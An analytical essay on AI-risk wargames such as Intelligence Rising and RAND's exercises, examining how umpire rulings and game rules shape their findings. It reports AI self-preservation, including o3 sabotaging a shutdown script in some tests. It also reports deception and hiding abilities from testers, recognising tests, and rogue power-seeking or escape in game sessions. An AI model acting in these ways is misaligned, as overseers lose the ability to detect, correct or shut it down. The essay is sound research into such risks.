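In one session, the American labs failed to detect that an AI was seeking power. They tested it mainly for flagrant misconduct, which it would have avoided anyway because it accepted some ethical limits, so it passed. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes another session, in which the AI went rogue so openly that nobody could miss it, but the players failed to fix the problem. They had all the servers in the world unplugged, which took a few months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players had also shut down every other AI that might have competed with it.

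That defeat was also a ruling, because the players didn't play out what the rogue AI did next. They discussed the final position and largely agreed that the AI would probably find a way to expand its power. A group that thought a superintelligence on a few computers would struggle to get any further could have called the same position a narrow victory.

Detection can also produce false alarms. In another reported game, the AI was aligned but kept hiding its abilities from the Western powers, who took this as a sign of misalignment. The AI's player explained only after the game that the aim had been a smooth transition. The formula above leaves out the harm from such false alarms, though a government that shuts down a safe AI may lose its best defence against an unsafe one.

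A bad draw doesn't always lead to disaster, because much depends on who plays the AI. In one game all the AIs were misaligned, but they refused to improve themselves rapidly because they doubted they could control the resulting superintelligences. With bolder players, the same draw could have ended very differently. Adler notes that his plans as the AI were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be, which makes the game easier for the humans. The facilitator can compensate by letting the AI's schemes succeed easily. One player suspected that AIs were more persuasive in the exercise than they would be in reality.

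The draw also does not settle the AI's behaviour for the whole game, because an AI that is safe when it follows its rules can become dangerous while still following them if the rules or its operators change. In the session with the power-seeking AI, one of its goals was to follow its written specification, so the players consulted a real one from OpenAI. The AI put principles such as human rights first and its operator's instructions second. During a power struggle at an American lab, physical control of the computers became important because whoever had it could write those instructions. The AIs could also persuade people to rewrite the specification to suit the AIs' own values.

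Some games also track what people believe about an AI's safety, which can differ from how safe it is. One free-form game ended with sources rating an AGI's safety at 25% to 75%. According to Avin and colleagues, facilitators revealed any hidden facts in a debrief, too late for players to act on them. An online game set in the AI 2027 scenario gives the American team a score for "alignment confidence", based partly on safety tests and how open the labs are. A team can raise a score like this by publishing more test results, even if the AI becomes no safer.

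### What each rule assumes

RAND's exercise on rogue AI agents begins after safety work has failed. Smith and colleagues found that participants wanted rapid AI and cyber analysis, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place before such a crisis. All three help to limit the damage. Alignment research might have prevented the attack, but no player could try it, so its absence from the list is little evidence of its value either way.

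| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures exercise | RAND's rogue-agent exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can effort buy safety? | Yes, through safety technologies and validation | Not for the first AI if the draw comes at the start, perhaps for later ones | Not during play |
| Do labs fail together? | No, if the umpire rolls separately | Copies of a model share its goals; the rule between labs isn't public | The scenario decides |
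| Does failure show before deployment? | Only if the umpire reveals the check in time | Only if the players' tests catch it | No, the attack reveals it |
| Can players reverse a failure? | No, everyone loses | Sometimes, if they act quickly | They can limit the damage |

### How the assumptions compare with real AI systems

Safety work does make AI models somewhat safer. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported on training designed to stop models from secretly breaking rules or withholding information. In their tests, the rate of these covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. That supports a rule like Intelligence Rising's, in which safety work improves the odds. But the model also became more likely to recognise that it was being tested, which accounted for part of the improvement.

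Such a rate is also hard to turn into a single roll for "safe" or "unsafe". If an AI had a 0.4% chance of causing a disaster on each task, it would almost certainly cause one within a few thousand tasks. Most covert actions in these tests were far less serious than a disaster, so the real risk per task is far lower. The umpire still has to decide whether to roll once for the system or every time people rely on it.

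Kokotajlo suggests that more training might not help, because overseers can easily see whether an AI has finished a task but often can't tell whether it was honest about how. Training may then reward the appearance of honesty, and an AI that stays honest even when this lowers its score will tend to lose that habit. In his account of the fictional Agent-3, about 95% of research effort and experimental computing power goes into capabilities. If he is right about training, moving researchers to safety would help only if they found better ways to judge the AI's behaviour. A rule that gives a fixed bonus for each safety technology would then be too generous.

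The evidence favours a roll that labs at least partly share, so that they tend to fail together. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Wrong answers on a test aren't the same as bad goals, but companies that use similar data and training methods probably share some weaknesses in alignment too.

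Testing before deployment sometimes works. In March 2025 Anthropic described an experiment in which it trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The team that failed, like many outside testers, had no access to the model's internal workings or training data. But the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes a passing result less reliable. In the exercise's formula, d is clearly above zero, but it may fall as the AI becomes more capable.

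Companies have reversed failures as well. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it made the model excessively flattering. The stakes are much higher in the AI 2027 ending where AI development slows down, in which OpenBrain discovers that its most capable model is misaligned and shuts it down. Less reassuringly, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in May 2025 that in 7 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged a shutdown script despite instructions to allow the shutdown.

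The flattering model made no attempt to stay in use, and o3 had no way to copy itself to other computers during Palisade's test. The AI in the Washington exercise, however, escaped to other computers. An umpire could therefore make r, the chance of repair, depend on the AI's abilities, setting it high for a system like today's chatbots and low for an AI that can survive outside its owner's data centres. Players who caught a problem early would then have a good chance of fixing it, and that chance would fall with each turn of delay.

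## How do the games decide what rivals and governments do?

How quickly anyone acts on a dangerous AI depends on governments and competing companies, and a game can determine what they do in three ways. Suppose the American team proposes a treaty to pause AI development. If another player represents China, that person decides whether to sign and can ask for something in return. If nobody plays China, the umpire decides how it responds, perhaps by rolling dice. In a scripted exercise, the organisers decide China's actions before play begins, so the proposal can't affect them.

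Many games mix these methods. In Intelligence Rising, a person may decide that China attacks an American company, but the umpire decides whether the attack works and how other countries react to it.

### Rules about power and politics

Teams in Intelligence Rising spend points of hard power (mainly military force), soft power (influence) and cyber power to act against each other. Suppose each side in a contest rolls three dice, and the side with more fives and sixes wins. The two sides tie 34% of the time, so the attacker wins 33% of contests if ties go to the defender and 67% if ties go to the attacker. The rule for ties therefore determines whether attack or defence has the advantage between equal powers.

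A team can also sign a treaty and break it in secret, but it must pass a defection check, which is harder if the treaty includes more verification. The assumption is that governments and companies will cheat when they expect to get away with it, so treaties depend more on inspections than on trust or shared interest.

How often the umpire rolls matters as much as the odds. Suppose cheating has a 70% chance of going unnoticed under weak verification and a 30% chance under strong verification. If the umpire rolls once for the whole treaty, those are the final odds. If the umpire rolls every round, the chance of staying hidden for three rounds, or six years, falls to 34% under weak verification and 3% under strong. Rolling every round therefore makes even a poorly verified treaty fairly safe against long projects, though a quick attempt to build AGI could still succeed. If the umpire rolls only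 when a team cheats, nobody is wrongly accused. Real inspectors raise false alarms, which can also end a treaty.

In the game, a US government that wants to nationalise an AI company must clear extra hurdles. This implies that courts, legislators and shareholders can stop a president from taking over a laboratory. A team with a 70% chance of clearing each of three hurdles succeeds only 34% of the time. The rule has some historical support, since the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War. But Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in 1917 under a law Congress had passed the year before. An umpire could reasonably lower the hurdles once the public is frightened enough, which is usually when teams in these games attempt nationalisation.

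The umpire rolls dice every two turns to decide an election. With two-year turns, this matches the American presidential calendar and gives a game of ten to fourteen years two or three elections. If each election has an even chance of changing the party in power, the same party governs throughout in 25% of games with two elections and 12.5% of games with three. A treaty that depends on one party's support is therefore unlikely to last. If the umpire never rolls for a change of leader in Beijing, China becomes the steadier partner, whatever its player intends.

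All the teams share one global stability score. Suppose a provocative move gives a team one point of power and lowers global stability by one point. The team keeps the whole gain, but every team shares the loss. If four teams each make one such move a round, a score of eight reaches zero in two rounds, and everyone loses even though nobody started a war. This rule implies that small crises add up and that no country can profit from disorder. The first assumption is plausible for a world with nuclear weapons, but the second is more doubtful, because a government that is losing the race might welcome some chaos if it slowed the leader down. According to the facilitators, disruptions to the supply of computer chips slow AI progress in the game without stopping it, and also lower stability. A team that is behind may still decide that such a disruption is worthwhile.

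### The Singapore Agreement

One reported game of Intelligence Rising shows how rulings of this kind combine. The teams were China, Tencent, Alphabet and the United States, which was played by two people. The American players wanted to stop dangerous AI by treaty, and all four teams signed the "Singapore Agreement", named after the voice channel where they negotiated it. Under it, the United States would police AI research at Alphabet, and China would do the same at Tencent.

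The American players thought this would stop progress. Then the umpire explained that companies no player controlled, such as Sony and OpenAI, would continue. Meanwhile, China had built up so much cyber power that it was close to winning outright. To prevent this, the Americans agreed to ignore Alphabet's development of autonomous cyber weapons, which the treaty forbade. Alphabet went further and started working on AGI. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers, the United States responded with nuclear weapons, and China ended up dominating the world.

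At no fewer than ten points, a different ruling could have changed this ending:

| Point in the game | What the umpire ruled or allowed | A plausible alternative | Likely effect on the ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's early spending on cyber power | The first rolls failed, but the spending still brought lasting gains | A failed roll brings nothing | China isn't close to winning, so the US has less reason to break the treaty |
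| A naval clash near Taiwan | No more AI talks that round | Talks continue | The treaty comes earlier, with more time to add inspections |
| China leaves its promise to give up a cyber point out of the final draft | The omission stands | American lawyers notice it | China's lead shrinks, and its later cyberattack breaks a promise |
| Companies outside the treaty | Some keep advancing, despite pressure from Alphabet and Tencent | They stop | Alphabet has less reason to go first |
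| Alphabet's work on AGI | Everyone learns of it at once | A roll for secrecy | Alphabet may get to roll for AGI with its full team |
| The American response | The US has used both its actions | One emergency action | The US stops Alphabet itself |
| A Chinese military attack | Other countries would condone it | They would condemn it | China keeps to anonymous cyberattacks |
| Damage to Alphabet | One unit of talent is left | Most researchers can still work | With three dice, the chance of AGI is 70% instead of 33% |
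| An American offer to join a Chinese-led coalition | Congress is very unlikely to agree | A frightened Congress is easier to persuade | The US doesn't use nuclear weapons |
| The nuclear attack | China's cyber network survives, and most of the world is barely affected | Global stability falls to zero | Everyone loses |

China's final safety roll could have gone wrong too, and then everyone would also have lost.

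The ruling about the other companies was reasonable in principle, because a treaty doesn't bind those who haven't signed it. Its effect depends on how far behind those companies were, which the account doesn't give. If they were two levels down the technology tree and could climb one level per round, the treaty would gain four years even if they never paused, but it would gain nothing if they were already even with Alphabet. An umpire who says only that "others keep advancing" leaves the players to guess how large the gap is, and Alphabet guessed that somebody else might soon get there first.

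The secrecy ruling contradicted the logic of the defection check. The treaty had no arbiter and gave governments few assurances of oversight, so a cheat should have had good odds of staying hidden, but Alphabet's was exposed immediately. Alphabet's player wanted to work in secret but hadn't understood how secret actions worked, and the team had already assigned its researchers openly. The umpire wrote afterwards that Alphabet could plausibly have kept the project from the US government and that dice should have decided this, but that the move had come as a surprise.

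The umpire also influenced what China chose to do. The Chinese player had been considering only anonymous cyberattacks until the umpire said, in a private call, that the world would condone military force. The player then spent three points of hard power and seven of cyber power on an open attack. Real leaders have to guess how other countries will react to an invasion, but this player had just heard the reaction from the person who would decide it. An umpire could avoid this by giving the player an adviser's estimate, such as a 60% chance that most allies stay neutral, and rolling dice to decide the reaction after the attack.

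The umpire suspended the AI talks during the naval clash, in effect assuming that governments don't negotiate about weapons while their forces are fighting, but they sometimes do. In May 1972 the United States mined North Vietnamese harbours that Soviet ships were using, and less than three weeks later Nixon and Brezhnev signed a treaty limiting missile defences. The ruling was defensible because the clash in the game was more direct, with each side having sunk one of the other's ships. But it removed a round of negotiation, which represents two years in this game.

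The limit on actions had a similar effect. One American player realised what Alphabet was doing about two minutes before the end of the turn, when the United States had no actions left. The player later thought of announcing that the army would occupy Alphabet and letting the umpire decide whether that was allowed. A real government can make a third decision in two years. The rule keeps the game moving, but it also prevents a government that has used up its actions from enforcing its own treaty.

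If a second umpire had an 80% chance of agreeing with each of the ten rulings, the chance of agreeing with all of them would be 11%. Different rulings could still have led to a similar ending, since China's player had played before, bargained well and might have won some other way. But the account is much better evidence of one umpire's views about treaties than of how real treaties fail.

### Rivals written in advance

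RAND's exercises avoid this problem by fixing the rival's behaviour beforehand. Girven counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, among them Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and one called Cyber Surprise. A run takes two hours and has two turns, each of which opens with an expert's briefing that players can ask questions about. Here is what three of the scripts settle in advance:

| Scenario | Runs | What the script decides | What players can still dispute |
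|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, then an American company says it has got there | Whether the technical claims are true, and how much being first is worth |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack hits the US and other countries, and a week later rogue AI agents turn out to be behind it | Who is responsible, but only in the first turn |
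| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons | Whether to restrict AI models or go after particular groups, and when to escalate |

In Two Moonshots, the players know what China intends but not whether it can succeed. Predd, Chessen and Smith found that players' advice depended on how they judged China's chances. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold China back. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. The exercise can't show whether Beijing would have agreed, because nobody plays China and the second turn presents the same event, about an American company, whether players recommend an understanding or sabotage.

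The first briefing in Robot Insurgency describes an attack through self-driving cars, drones, robots and infrastructure that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, with similar attacks around the world. It doesn't identify the attacker. According to Smith and colleagues, players thought an attack by China would be an act of war and would call for a forceful response, to stop China from moving in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted China in a broad coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help within days to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible, but also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be infected.

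The second briefing then reveals that AI agents were responsible, whatever the players recommended a week earlier. If a group had advised the president to mobilise against China, China would now have good reason to distrust a request for help, and its forces might already be on alert. But the published script gives that group the same second turn as a group that kept its options open. The facilitator asks both to look back at their earlier advice, so they can discuss the damage, but they don't have to deal with it. The consequences of blaming the wrong country may be the most dangerous part of such a crisis, yet they come up only if the players mention them.

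Some of the background is scripted too. The exercises are set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players should assume that politics and foreign relations are much as they are today unless the scenario specifies otherwise. This suits a two-hour exercise because nobody has to learn a fictional world. It also assumes that the crisis will come before the approach of advanced AI has changed relations between the great powers. In the Singapore Agreement game, those relations had changed beyond recognition before anyone attempted to build AGI.

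A script can also take away an option that players have just found. In RAND's European exercises, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, to carry out cyberattacks. According to Shamir and colleagues, players had some leverage over the model in the first turn, but lost it in the second, when the script introduced a competitor with open weights, which anyone can download and run. This amounts to a claim that controls on one company soon stop working because an uncontrolled substitute appears. That may well be true, but the players can't test how long the substitute takes to appear or whether a different policy would have delayed it.

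A large advantage of scripts is that every group faces the same rival. If two groups react differently to the same Chinese programme, the difference comes from the players or the discussion, not from a change in the umpire's outlook. RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs, but its four groups are still far easier to compare than four games of Intelligence Rising.

RAND counted 50 participants across the four runs of Robot Insurgency, of whom 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere and 17 were current or former officials. Eleven of the officials were in the same session, which had no analysts, while another session had one official and eleven analysts. The runs are therefore better evidence of what people who study AI policy would advise than of what a real cabinet would do.

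Repeating a game gives more evidence about how players behave, but not about how the rival would. In November, Shenk, Girven and colleagues published results from 26 games about economic disruption, played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could replace whole categories of workers very quickly. But they were reacting to a shock that the organisers wrote, so another 26 games would add no evidence about how likely that shock is. Similarly, the organisers of Two Moonshots made China's decisions once, and every group has responded to those same decisions, so more runs would not show how likely China is to make them.

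RAND could make its scripts respond without hiring an umpire for every actor. For future runs of Robot Insurgency, the team is considering letting players trace the attack quickly, or using a version of the scenario in which the country has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. Organisers could do the same for the rival by writing two versions of the second turn, one for groups that confronted China and one for groups that contacted it. Both would still rest on the organisers' opinion of China, but readers could compare them and object to either. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a more flexible exercise, held in July 2026, in which members of Congress played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing. The agent was trained on Chinese doctrine and over 150 documented cyber operations, and it adapted to the players' moves.

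### Rivals played by people

A person playing a government can respond to anything, but may not respond as the real government would. One American player in the Singapore Agreement game wondered afterwards whether they had been playing a Kamala Harris administration or an altruist who had infiltrated it, and admitted to switching between the two. The Chinese player thought real Chinese politicians would care more about their position at home, and less about China's reputation abroad, than the player had in the game.

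Designers can reduce this problem by telling players what their actor wants. Two games using the AI Futures exercise show how much such a brief might matter. In the first, the US government was more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect the real one to be. Its brief resembled a strategy from *AI 2040*, in which Larsen, Dean and colleagues recommend an international effort to delay superintelligence until 2040. The United States led an agreement to pause AI development, the pause held, and the humans won easily.

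In the second game, "Optimal China", China was the cautious and competent player instead. It regarded both human extinction and American dominance through AI as unacceptable. The other players acted more or less as the organisers expect their real counterparts to, and this time the AIs won easily.

A player in both games attributes the difference to what each country could expect without a deal. The United States had far more computing power, so its alternative to a treaty was probably to win the race, at some risk that AI would take over. A China that expected to lose would accept almost any offer that gave it a share of the future. When China made the proposal, it had little to offer the United States, which was ahead and didn't worry much about the risk. China couldn't even win over trading partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the Americans.

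Suppose, for illustration, that without a deal there is a 40% chance that AI takes over, and that otherwise the United States controls 80% of the future and China 20%. The United States can then expect 48% of the future and China 12%. Now suppose a pause cuts the risk of takeover to 10%, leaving the two countries 90% to divide. The United States gains from any deal that gives it more than 53% of that 90%, and China from any deal that gives it more than 13%. Many possible deals would therefore benefit both countries, and a worried American president would look for one.

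A president who ignores the risk of takeover expects an 80% share without a deal, so would refuse anything less. China would still gain by accepting the remaining 20%, because a fifth of a much safer future is worth 18% to it, compared with 12% from the race. China could therefore have secured a pause by conceding American leadership. But the brief that the organisers wrote before play required China to treat American dominance as unacceptable. China's defeat may be due partly to that instruction and only partly to its lack of leverage.

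Other rulings also mattered. The facilitator usually plays the rest of the world in this exercise, so Brazil's fear of the United States was probably the facilitator's judgement rather than a player's. The game also began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to build a coalition or catch up in computing power. Kokotajlo thought China could have pushed harder for a deal early on and wanted to see somebody try.

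China's leverage could also have changed during the game. Taiwan became much more important after missile strikes destroyed many of the world's data centres, because new chips then made up a larger share of the remaining computing power. If strikes destroy 80% of the world's AI chips, and Taiwan can make 2% of the old total each month, a month's output rises to 10% of what remains. If China could threaten Taiwan's chip factories, it would have had something to bargain with, provided the umpire treated the threat as credible.

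The two endings fit the player's explanation, but each comes from a single run. If the briefs made no difference and the humans had an even chance in every game, two games would still end differently half the time. The games also differed in more than the briefs, since a luckier draw of the AI's goals could have saved the humans in the second. If the organisers played each version four times and the humans won every game with a cautious America and lost every game with a cautious China, the chance of that result from luck alone would be 1 in 256. The organisers could also use the same set of AI goals for both versions, so that neither government faced an easier AI.

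## How much of what a game finds was put there by its rules?

Repeating a game evens out the luck of the dice, but not the effect of a rule that stays the same in every run. Suppose an umpire makes it hard for the American government to take over an AI company and easy for the Chinese government. After 40 games, the umpire will have seen far more takeovers in China and may report this as a pattern, but anyone who knew the rule could have predicted it before the first game. This is the circularity problem, in which a recurring result may only reflect an assumption that the designers put into the rules.

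A pattern supports a claim about the world only if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(pattern | claim is true) / P(pattern | claim is false)

If the rules produce the pattern in 95% of games whether or not the claim is true, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a thousand games leave the claim as probable as before. Suppose instead that the players know something about real governments and act on it, so that the pattern appears in 95% of games if the claim is true and in 85% if it is false. The ratio is then 1.12. If the pattern appeared in 43 independent games in a row, it would multiply the odds on the claim by about 120. But games with the same rules, the same umpires and the same kind of player aren't independent. If all the players got their view of governments from the same few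 books, 43 games provide little more evidence than one.

Readers treat such patterns as evidence. Axios reported that Intelligence Rising "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that facilitating the game has made them much more worried that a race to build AI could lead to war.

### The umpire as the dominant player

Military wargamers had this argument before AI games existed. In *Adjudication* (*Naval War College Review*, 2013), Downes-Martin argues that war games give unreliable results on new kinds of problem because organisers treat the players' decisions as the game's main output and assume that umpires are impartial controllers, when umpires are really the dominant players.

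He had set out the steps in a 2011 conference talk. In a game about a small battle, the umpire can use physics and records of past fighting to work out what could happen, and then only has to pick one of those outcomes. Nobody has such records for an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, because there has never been one. The umpire therefore has to decide what could happen, then what did happen, and then how much of it each team finds out. The umpire knows no more about such a problem than the players do, so the players end up responding to a world that the umpire has made up. Expert advisers don't solve this, because if they know more than the players, the organisers should have asked them to play.

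Some parts of an AI game have precedents, such as espionage, elections and arms control treaties. But there are no past cases of a superintelligence escaping or of a company automating its own research, and those events usually decide the game.

Downes-Martin also argues that a player's decisions as president are a poor guide to what a real president would decide, because people are bad at predicting what they would do if they knew different things. He recommends that analysts study the umpires as closely as the players and treat beliefs as the game's output, recording why each team made its move, what message it meant to send, and what message the other side received. A nuclear war game at the US Naval War College in 2009 collected this kind of data. In an AI game, the American team might pause a training run to show that it wants to negotiate, and the Chinese team might assume the run had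 failed. The analyst would report this misunderstanding rather than the war the umpire ruled it had caused.

This remedy depends on players' beliefs staying the same between a game and a real crisis. Downes-Martin offers that as a hypothesis, and it may not hold for beliefs about AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players' beliefs about AI change a great deal over a game, although this is only the facilitators' impression.

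### What a war game can establish

Robert Rubel, who chaired the Naval War College's war gaming department, takes a milder view in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006). He calls the knowledge that games produce "indicative". At best, a game indicates what could happen and which causes might have which effects.

Rubel uses the term "game artifact" for a result that comes from a defect in the simulation. In 2000 the college ran a large game about fast decision-making over computer networks. A few experts played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed them to decide quickly. This let commanders strike first, and they won an overwhelming victory. The organisers concluded that speed of command was very valuable. Rubel, who watched the game, thinks the leadership, which decided quickly because the directors pressed it to, was too unrealistic to support that conclusion.

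How much an analyst can learn from an outcome also depends on the type of adjudication. With fixed rules, the analyst can trace the result back to the decisions that caused it. A free umpire sometimes starts with the situation that the sponsors want players to face next, then works out what must have happened to bring it about. According to Rubel, such a game can expose flaws in a plan but can't show who would win.

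He also warns against counting how often something happens, because the umpires may have caused it on purpose. Suppose several ships of the same type sink in each of two games, but in one game the umpires sank them to see how commanders would handle the reports. An analyst who didn't know this could take the losses in both games as evidence of a weakness in the ship.

### How the 43-game study was made

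The findings on Intelligence Rising are mostly patterns of this kind. The three facilitators, Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher, ran 20, 19 and 15 games, some jointly. They also helped design the game, and they wrote the paper with Alexander Saeri, who did not facilitate any games. Report forms existed for 17 of the 43 games, and the facilitators had written reports to clients for about a quarter. For at least 15 or so games, they had only their memories, in some cases from almost four years earlier.

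Saeri gave the three facilitators the forms from their own games, and each answered three questions alone. They then sorted their answers into groups in a discussion that Saeri led. Answering separately was sensible, but the answers still weren't independent, because the facilitators had been exchanging lessons from their games for years.

The forms may also have influenced which events the study identified as recurring. On the forms, facilitators were asked to rank how strongly eleven themes had featured in a game, including espionage, military threats, agreements between states and competition for researchers. All four appear in the study's list of recurring events. They may be there because they matter, or because the facilitators had been looking for them.

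An early decision about which teams to include shows how an umpire's ruling can become a rule. In the free-form games, the designers tried other teams and found that actors who neither had advanced AI research nor directly governed it made little difference. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite this as a reason that a game with so few actors can still be plausible. But in a free-form game the umpire decides how much a smaller country can achieve, and later players couldn't challenge that judgement because those countries no longer had teams.

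### Would the finding survive the opposite rule?

A simple test for circularity is to find a rule that could produce the pattern by itself, imagine that the designers had chosen the opposite rule, and ask what the same players would then do. If the pattern disappears, it came from the rule. Often part of the pattern would survive, and that part is worth reporting as a finding.

| Pattern in the study | Rule with the same effect | Opposite rule | What would probably survive |
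|---|---|---|---|
| Governments lag behind companies | AI products cause problems unless governments act early | Companies need a licence for each product | Government players mostly react instead of planning ahead |
| Nationalisation is easier in China | The US has to pass extra checks | China has to pass them | Players expect Chinese companies to obey the state |
| Global stability falls | AI products bring "concerns" that lower it | Products also bring benefits that raise it | Damage from hostile moves |
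| Several teams finish together | Long rounds, and published breakthroughs that everyone can use | Short rounds and secret breakthroughs | Occasional ties |
| Good outcomes need coordination | Each team rolls separately for safety, and one failure is fatal | One shared roll | Coordination helps if it buys time for safety work |
| The runner-up attacks the leader | Coming second counts as losing | Every surviving team scores | Attacks out of fear of the rival's values |

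Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. The lag that follows when governments don't is therefore an assumption. The rules left open whether governments would act early, and mostly they didn't. Even when companies were automating jobs on a large scale or building the most advanced AI, some government players were still working on misinformation and data governance. These results reflect the players' choices, though a team with two actions a turn might struggle to do better.

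The most interesting evidence on nationalisation is that players on the Chinese government and company teams often spent most of their turns around the same table. The facilitators had introduced them as separate teams, no rule required them to cooperate, and nobody had told them to. Their sitting together shows how the players imagined China, but it is much weaker evidence about how Tencent would behave. Of the 35 games with a recorded location, all but one were for groups in Europe or the United States.

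The rule on nationalisation also influenced larger conclusions. The facilitators write that China was generally more successful at coordinating the development of safe AI, in large part because it could nationalise its companies more easily. They also found China steadier than the United States, where a dice roll for an election can change the government. Over the years they have grown more accepting of China winning the race, especially if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states. They may be right, but some of their reasons come from rules they wrote about American politics.

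In one example from the study, global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, a loss of one to two points a turn. If AI products also raised stability by a point a turn, through benefits such as new medicines or cheaper energy, the same moves by the players would lower it slowly or not at all.

The effect of turn length on ties is easy to calculate. If two teams each have a chance p of finishing in a given turn, the chance that they tie for first place is

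P(tie) = p / (2 − p)

With three dice and a two-year round, p is 70% and the teams tie 54% of the time. If the round is divided into eight three-month turns, with the same 70% chance over two years, p is 14% per turn and the chance of a tie drops to 8%. The facilitators describe the usual ending of the game as "winners take all", with several teams reaching the top level on the final turn. That ending depends heavily on the length of the turns. The facilitator can also introduce a breakthrough as an independent discovery, which helps trailing teams catch up.

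Some observations don't come from the published rules. Players often objected to scenarios in which a single company became rich enough to control the future, even though the published victory conditions let a company win by gaining a large enough lead in power. The facilitators suspect that players have a blind spot here, and mention the East India Company as a precedent. In some games, governments took strong action on AI safety early and then lost interest, though no published rule makes attention fade.

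Some games left out of the study may provide a partial test of the government lag. These games used a "policy tree" that the designers added in 2023, which gives players ready-made policies based on research into how to govern advanced AI. If government players act earlier in these games, part of the lag came from asking them to invent policy on the spot. If they still act late, the finding that governments lag becomes more convincing.

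### Why did no team delay deployment?

At the last step of almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy AGI or CAIS the option of waiting. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns. This is the best candidate for a real discovery because, unlike a fall in stability, it was the players' own decision. If facilitators offered the choice in 40 games, and the games were independent, the absence of such delays would mean with 95% confidence that teams delay for this reason less than about 7% of the time.

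But that figure is for teams playing under these rules, whose victory conditions reward deployment. To a team that only wants to win, a catastrophe in which everyone loses is no worse than a rival's victory. On the last turn, such a team should deploy if it has no other way to win, even if its system has only a 5% chance of being safe.

Real executives presumably think human extinction is worse than coming second. Count a win as 1, an ending without a win as 0, and a catastrophe as −L. If s is the chance that the system is safe, deploying on the last turn is worth s − (1 − s)L, so a team should do it only if

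s > L / (1 + L)

If L is 0, as in the game's scoring, any chance of success is enough. If L is 1, the system must have more than a 50% chance of being safe, and if L is 99, more than a 99% chance. The players have to choose L based on their own sense of the role.

If the umpire rolls separately for each system, a rival that is about to deploy doesn't change this threshold, because a second system adds a second way to fail. With one shared roll, a second system adds no danger, so a team that expects a rival to deploy should deploy too, whatever the value of L. The argument that somebody else will build it anyway is therefore much stronger under a shared roll, unless deploying first would stop the rival.

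Long turns also make waiting harder. A player who delays for one round delays for two years. If three rivals each have a 70% chance of finishing in that time, the chance that at least one finishes is 97%. Over three months, at the same speed, it would be about 36%.

Rubel saw something similar in naval games, where players took more risks than real commanders would because no real lives were at stake and nothing came after the last move. A team that decides in the final minutes of a four-hour session whether to deploy an AI system is in the same position.

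The players' backgrounds could strengthen the finding or weaken it. In ten games more than half of them worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 more than half were training to. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, where many people work on risks from AI. If even these players don't wait, less worried people seem unlikely to. But they were playing a part, and people who expect AI companies to be reckless may play them that way. The facilitators say players generally portrayed the companies as less responsible than either government. Four games were for AI companies, but the study doesn't separate them, so it doesn't show whether their staff played differently.

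Players could show restraint at other times. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that deciding to pause development before AGI or CAIS often led to better outcomes. So the finding covers only the moment when a team has a finished system and needs just one successful safety roll to win.

### What real companies did in 2026

Real companies have delayed AI models over safety, though not at the stage the game describes. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 1 September it was planning a broad release, with the strongest cyber capabilities limited at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOS* (2026). The delay was closer to weeks than to a two-year turn.

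Anthropic's decision is harder to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that the company was using heavily in its own work but had no plans to release. Anthropic called this standard research practice, saying it trains many exploratory models that it never intends to release.

In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who worried that AI was outgrowing human control. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can…* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the options staff were debating: keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products, or stop training more powerful models. Neither company had announced a plan.

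Some evidence also supports the game's pessimism. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude after a dispute over safety limits, and that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

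These events show that companies sometimes delay over safety. They don't show what a company would do if it had a system that could transform the world and believed a rival was about to finish one. They also show that a company can use a model internally without releasing it, an option missing from the choice between deploying and waiting. A company that does this keeps much of the research advantage, but also the risk that the model escapes or sabotages its work. If the facilitators offered this option, many teams would probably take it, and the researchers would then have to specify whether it counts as a delay.

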